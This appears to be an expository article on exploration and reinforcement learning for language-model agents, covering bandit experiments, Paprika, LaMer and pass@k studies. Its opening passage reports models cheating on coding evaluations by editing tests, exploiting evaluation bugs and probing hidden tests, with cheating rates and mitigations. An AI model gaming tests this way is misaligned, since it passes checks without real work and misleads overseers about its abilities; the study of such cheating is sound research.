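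Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. A model can use the same details to repair its program or to work out what a cheat has to produce. Making the tests read-only preserved most of the legitimate performance and stopped models from editing the tests, but not from cheating in other ways.

Cheating also depended heavily on the instructions. On competition problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time when told only to implement the description and leave the tests alone. When strictly instructed to stop at a faulty test, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. On SWE-bench, giving GPT-5 an explicit way to stop and ask for human help reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. The models could therefore often question a test they failed, but they did so reliably only when the prompt or scaffold gave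 them that option.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem has persisted. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses strategies the task forbids. It notes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate.

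GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough to make its ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating attempts were counted as failures, more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when they were left out. METR considers none of these figures robust.

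In one of METR's examples, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. Submitting a program to learn from the result is exploration in the sense used earlier, and an agent that acts on what it learns may well score higher because of the feedback. But the agent has then learned how to satisfy the tests, which may not require correcting any error in its program. Keeping tests private guards against this only while the agent can't find out what they contain.

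## Reinforcement learning for exploration

An agent that submits a program just to see the test results gives up a chance of success now for information that may help later. Reinforcement learning strengthens that choice only if it credits the earlier submission for the later success. Whether training for success also teaches a model to seek information therefore depends largely on how far back the training assigns credit.

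### Greedy models before and after training

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured three faults in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models played 50-round bandit games.

The first fault was greediness. When given ten arms and prompted to reason, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25%. These shares stopped rising after about ten rounds. A model that tries 65% of the arms will miss the best one in about a third of its runs, however well it chooses among the arms it tries.

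The second fault was copying. Schmied and colleagues gave the models a history of random choices that ended with one action repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent action up to 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. This is similar to how small models anchored on a failed program in the prompt and copied it. The largest model chose the most frequent action only 14% of the time, but it usually chose the action with the highest reward so far instead.

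The third fault was a gap between stating the right rule and acting on it. The researchers told the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's score and act on the result. Its calculations identified the right arm 87% of the time. When they did, the model picked that arm only 21% of the time and picked the best of the arms it had already tried 58% of the time. By the paper's definitions, those two choices can differ only when the model has never tried the right arm, so the gap was mostly a failure to try new arms.

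Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with a variant of PPO, the algorithm used in RLEF. The models reasoned in words before each choice, and the training reinforced reasoning that led to higher rewards. This reduced regret for both models. The share of ten arms that the 2-billion-parameter model tried rose from 40% to about half, after an initial fall. The model also copied less. After histories with at most ten repetitions, it chose the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still copied heavily after long repetitions.

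Reasoning mattered a great deal. Without it, the trained model barely matched the untrained model with reasoning. Doubling the reasoning limit from 256 to 512 tokens let the smallest model match the trained 9-billion-parameter one.

Because the model still tried only half of the arms, Schmied and colleagues added 1 to the training reward whenever it chose an untried arm. Coverage rose from 50% to 70%, and regret fell further. This bonus rewards useful behaviour in a ten-armed bandit, where every arm is worth trying at least once. But a coding agent can write endless new programs without learning anything, and the same bonus would reward those too.

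The largest improvement came from software that tried every arm once before the model took over. With that help, the untrained 27-billion-parameter model nearly matched UCB. Schmied and colleagues conclude that models choose well once they have enough information. But the test lasted only 50 rounds, and a greedy policy that starts by trying every arm can also do well in a test that short.

### Lower regret, more abandoned arms

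Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, looked at what such training does over a longer game. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits of 50 rounds, then tested them for 300. The prompt gave the number of pulls and average reward of each arm. They compared four kinds of training:

- **Imitation:** the model learned to reproduce about 32,000 of UCB's choices, including the calculations behind them.
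- **Actual reward:** reinforcement learning used whatever the chosen arm paid.
- **Strategic reward:** reinforcement learning used the chosen arm's true average, rescaled so that the worst arm earned 0 and the best earned 1.
- **Algorithmic reward:** the model earned 1 for choosing the same arm as UCB and 0 otherwise.

The strategic reward is

(μ(chosen arm) − μ(worst arm)) / (μ* − μ(worst arm)).

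If the arms have averages of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, choosing the middle one always earns a training reward of 0.6, whatever the outcome of that pull. This removes luck from the training signal, but it works only when the experimenter knows the true averages.

The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model performed on bandits with continuous rewards, the kind it trained on. Each player had 64 runs. A suffix failure here is a run in which the player never chose the best arm in the last 150 rounds.

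| Player | Average reward, first 50 rounds | Average reward, all 300 rounds | Rounds on the best arm | Runs with a suffix failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 71.7% | 16 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0 |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3 |
| Untrained model | 0.55 | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0 |
| Imitation | 0.92 | 1.05 | 81.3% | 4 |
| Actual reward | 0.81 | 1.01 | 79.8% | 3 |
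| Strategic reward | 0.84 | 1.01 | 81.1% | 4 |
| Algorithmic reward | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85.7% | 6 |

All four kinds of training raised the average reward, and the improvement held in games six times as long as the training games. But every trained version sometimes permanently stopped choosing the best arm, which the untrained model never did. Sanxing Chen and colleagues describe the trained agents as more prone to early, catastrophic failure.

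The evidence for this is fairly weak. On the same 64 bandits, a split of six failures to none would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but three or four failures to none could easily be chance, and UCB itself had three failures. The untrained model also explored poorly, because it kept spending rounds on bad arms long after it had enough evidence to drop them, so some of the exploration that training removed was wasteful.

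The smaller model's results complicate the claim further. Before training, it was already greedy and had suffix failures in 8 of 64 runs. After training, the number fell to 5 with the actual reward, 1 with the strategic reward and 6 with imitation, but rose to 11 with the algorithmic reward. Its average reward rose in every case. In this experiment and that of Schmied and colleagues, training for reward tended to make a very greedy model explore more, while it made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which explored too much, greedier. Both changes are consistent with a reward that favours whatever amount of exploration works best in the training game.

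### How the average can hide the failures

Suppose two players face the standard five-armed bandit, where each pull of a worse arm costs 0.2. A careful player spends 40 early pulls on worse arms and then always chooses the best one. A hasty player spends only 10, but in one run out of ten it then settles on a worse arm for good. Their average regret depends on the length of the game:

| Rounds | Careful player | Hasty player |
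|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 300 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 21.8 |

Training on games of 50 rounds would strongly favour the hasty player. A test over 300 rounds would show almost no difference, and only a longer test would show that the hasty player does worse. Similarly, the greedy policy in Sanxing Chen and colleagues' table earned as much as UCB over the first 50 rounds, although it got stuck in a quarter of its runs.

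Discounting further reduces the influence of later rewards on training. In the versions trained on actual and strategic rewards, a reward lost 5% of its weight for each round of delay, so one that arrived 50 rounds later counted for only about 8% of its value (0.95⁵⁰).

The algorithmic reward had a different problem, which is that a model can earn most of the reward for matching UCB without learning when UCB explores. UCB explores mostly at the start and later usually chooses the arm with the best average. In the first 50 rounds of its own runs, it made this greedy choice 83% of the time.

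The model's written reasoning shows what it learned instead. The UCB teacher scored an arm as

average reward + C√(log t / n),

where t is the round and n is the number of times it has pulled the arm. This adds log t to the simpler version given earlier, so the bonus of a neglected arm slowly grows until UCB tries it again. The trained model nearly always wrote log(n + 1) in place of log t. With C at 1, an arm pulled twice gets a bonus of 1.07 from UCB in round 10 and 1.69 in round 300. In the model's version the bonus stays at 0.74, so an arm that starts badly may never get another chance.

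The model also made errors applying its own formula. In one published example, it gave √(log 3 / 2) as 0.549, omitting the square root. Sanxing Chen and colleagues found that the correct UCB formula did appear early in training, often with wrong arithmetic. They suspect that training penalized the formula for bad results caused by the arithmetic.

The trained 7-billion-parameter models performed well with ten arms and often with a different type of reward. They did worse when rewards became noisier but the differences between arms stayed the same, which makes early rewards a less reliable guide to the best arm. Imitation training transferred badly from rewards of 0 and 1 to the other type. The model made mistakes with negative numbers, and in one setting 78% of its choices did not follow the scores it had calculated, so training on worked examples had not taught it to act reliably on its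 own calculations.

### Training on many kinds of task

A model trained to play bandits may learn only a rule for bandits. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Paprika, a method meant to teach a skill that carries over to other tasks. It uses ten groups of tasks in which the model must gather information over several turns. They include twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, murder mysteries and a bandit where the player gets 20 pulls and then names the best arm. One group is a toy version of debugging, in which the model guesses the rule behind a pattern, sees what its guess produces and revises it.

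For most tasks, Llama 3.1 8B first made 20 varied attempts. Tajwar and colleagues paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen worse one. They trained the model to imitate the better attempts and then to prefer them to the worse ones. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, this preference training uses a fixed set of recorded attempts, so the model does not keep playing as it improves. They chose this method because it needs less computation, but they expect continued play to work better.

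Favouring short successes indirectly rewards informative questions. Suppose a game of twenty questions has 1,024 equally likely answers. Guessing an answer at the start would succeed in one game out of 1,024 on average, while a question that splits the answers in half always rules out 512. Ten such questions identify the answer. A lucky guess can also produce a short success, but this will rarely happen across thousands of tasks.

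Training on all ten groups raised the average success rate by 47% of its original value. More importantly, training on only the other nine groups raised the model's success rate on the bandit from 42.25% to 62.25%. Success rates also rose on several other groups when they were left out of training, but hardly at all on Mastermind, a code-breaking game. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that training could have no effect on some new tasks, or even reduce performance.

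Some of the gain may come from following the answer format more reliably rather than from better exploration, because a badly formatted answer counted as a failure in the bandit and the other games run by fixed programs. However, the trained model also needed fewer turns to solve tasks, which suggests that it asked better questions. Scoring only correctly formatted attempts would separate the two effects.

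Tajwar and colleagues also used exploration to choose the training tasks. A model learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails. They estimated how much the model could learn from each group of tasks by dividing the standard deviation of its scores by their average, then used UCB to choose among the groups. In the game twenty questions, the success rate after three rounds of this training was 1.4 points higher than with random selection.

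### Rewarding later attempts for earlier discoveries

Paprika rewards efficient exploration within one attempt. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) introduces LaMer, which instead rewards success across several attempts at the same task. LaMer uses meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one. The model gets up to three attempts from the same starting position. After each failure it writes a reflection, as in *Reflexion*, and its next prompt contains the earlier attempts and reflections. Its weights do not change between attempts.

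The return for an action in attempt n is

(rewards from the rest of attempt n) + γ × (reward of attempt n + 1) + γ² × (reward of attempt n + 2) + …

with γ normally at 0.6. An action in a failed first attempt can therefore earn credit for helping the second one succeed.

A small example shows why this pays for early information. An agent has two attempts. It can go straight for the goal, which succeeds 30% of the time and teaches it nothing, so its second attempt also succeeds 30% of the time. Or it can spend its first attempt investigating, which succeeds only 10% of the time but raises its chance on the second attempt to 80%. Training that rewards only the current attempt prefers the first strategy, 0.3 to 0.1. With γ at 0.6, the strategies are worth

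0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.43 and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.53,

so investigating wins. If γ were below about 0.39, going straight for the goal would win again. *Kevin* used a similar discount to credit early kernels for later ones.

Yulun Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), MineSweeper, and the shopping tasks of WebShop. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with LaMer and with the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method.

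| Environment | Ordinary training, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three attempts | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In two of the three environments, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as expected of an agent that uses its first attempt to investigate. The WebShop result is striking because Shinn and colleagues found no significant benefit from reflections there. But Sokoban shows the whole board from the start, so LaMer's gain in that game cannot come from uncovering hidden information. The agent may instead have learned to correct a failed plan.

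The comparison does not isolate the effect of using feedback. LaMer's attempts were also more varied than those of the other trained agents, which makes it more likely that one succeeds by chance. The paper's main description of the tests does not make clear whether the ordinary agents saw their earlier attempts. A cleaner control would give LaMer three attempts without its memory, or with reflections from another task.

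The contents of the memory had a large effect on success rates. On Sokoban, a version trained with only records of its attempts solved 34.8% of tasks within three attempts, while a version trained with only its reflections solved 56.4%. On MineSweeper, the figures were 69.5% and 80.5%. Reflections alone also did slightly better than reflections and records together in all three environments. A short account of what went wrong seems more useful than the failed attempt itself, perhaps because it gives the model less to copy.

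To test transfer, Yulun Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of household task in ALFWorld and tested them on two others. LaMer solved 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training and 42.8% for prompting alone. On those that involved moving two objects, the figures were 50.2%, 36.0% and 21.2%. Both kinds of task resemble the training tasks, which included heating, cleaning and moving objects. LaMer also still performed best on Sokoban puzzles with more boxes and MineSweeper boards with more mines.

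Both methods learned from the same number of attempts, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because it had to generate its attempts one after another. The best discount factor γ was 0.9 in MineSweeper, where the player has to uncover hidden cells, and 0.6 in the other two environments.

### Does training narrow what a model can reach?

Exploration also takes place during training, where reinforcement learning can strengthen a solution only if the model happens to produce it. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether such training adds new solutions or just makes existing ones more likely.

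One study compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, code and visual problems. It used pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, with k reaching the hundreds or more. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts per problem solved about 9% more problems before reinforcement learning than after it.

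This pattern can occur with just two problems, for example, if training raises the chance of solving problem A from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowers the chance of solving problem B from 0.02 to 0.

| Attempts per problem | Original model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but someone who can run hundreds of attempts and reliably recognise the right answer would do better with the original model.

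Yue and colleagues also followed one model during training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell. On a set of competition maths problems, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The original model also assigned a high probability to a sample of the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning is limited by what the original model can already do. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

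Some correct maths answers could be lucky guesses reached by wrong reasoning. The researchers checked the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K by hand. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it got right, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in code, where lucky guesses are unlikely because a program has to pass many tests.

Lost variety explains only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the original model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's at large k. Varied attempts also don't guarantee success. In Yulun Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the untrained model produced the most varied attempts but solved the fewest tasks.

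This evidence does not establish that training cannot add anything new. A model that fails 256 times may still succeed on the next attempt, so pass@256 measures which solutions are reasonably likely, not a fixed limit. The experiments also cover only particular models and amounts of training. When Yue and colleagues generated 32 answers per training problem instead of 8, pass@k improved slightly, but the original model still scored higher at large k. They leave open whether much larger training runs would change the result.

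*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite. A curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the training tasks, could plausibly help with one cause of the problem, a lack of successes to reinforce. If a model solves a task 2% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail about 85% of the time. Easier versions of the task could produce some successes and help the model solve the harder version later.

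Feedback could widen the search too. Yue and colleagues suggest that a lack of interaction with an environment may partly explain their result, because their models answered each problem without learning from earlier attempts. A program that a model would write once in a thousand attempts from the problem alone may become likely after an error message rules out the model's first idea. RLEF offers some support for this, since its larger model still outperformed the untrained one with 100 programs per problem, though by a smaller margin. But some of the crossovers Yue and colleagues found appeared only with several hundred attempts, so 100 programs may be too few to settle the dispute.
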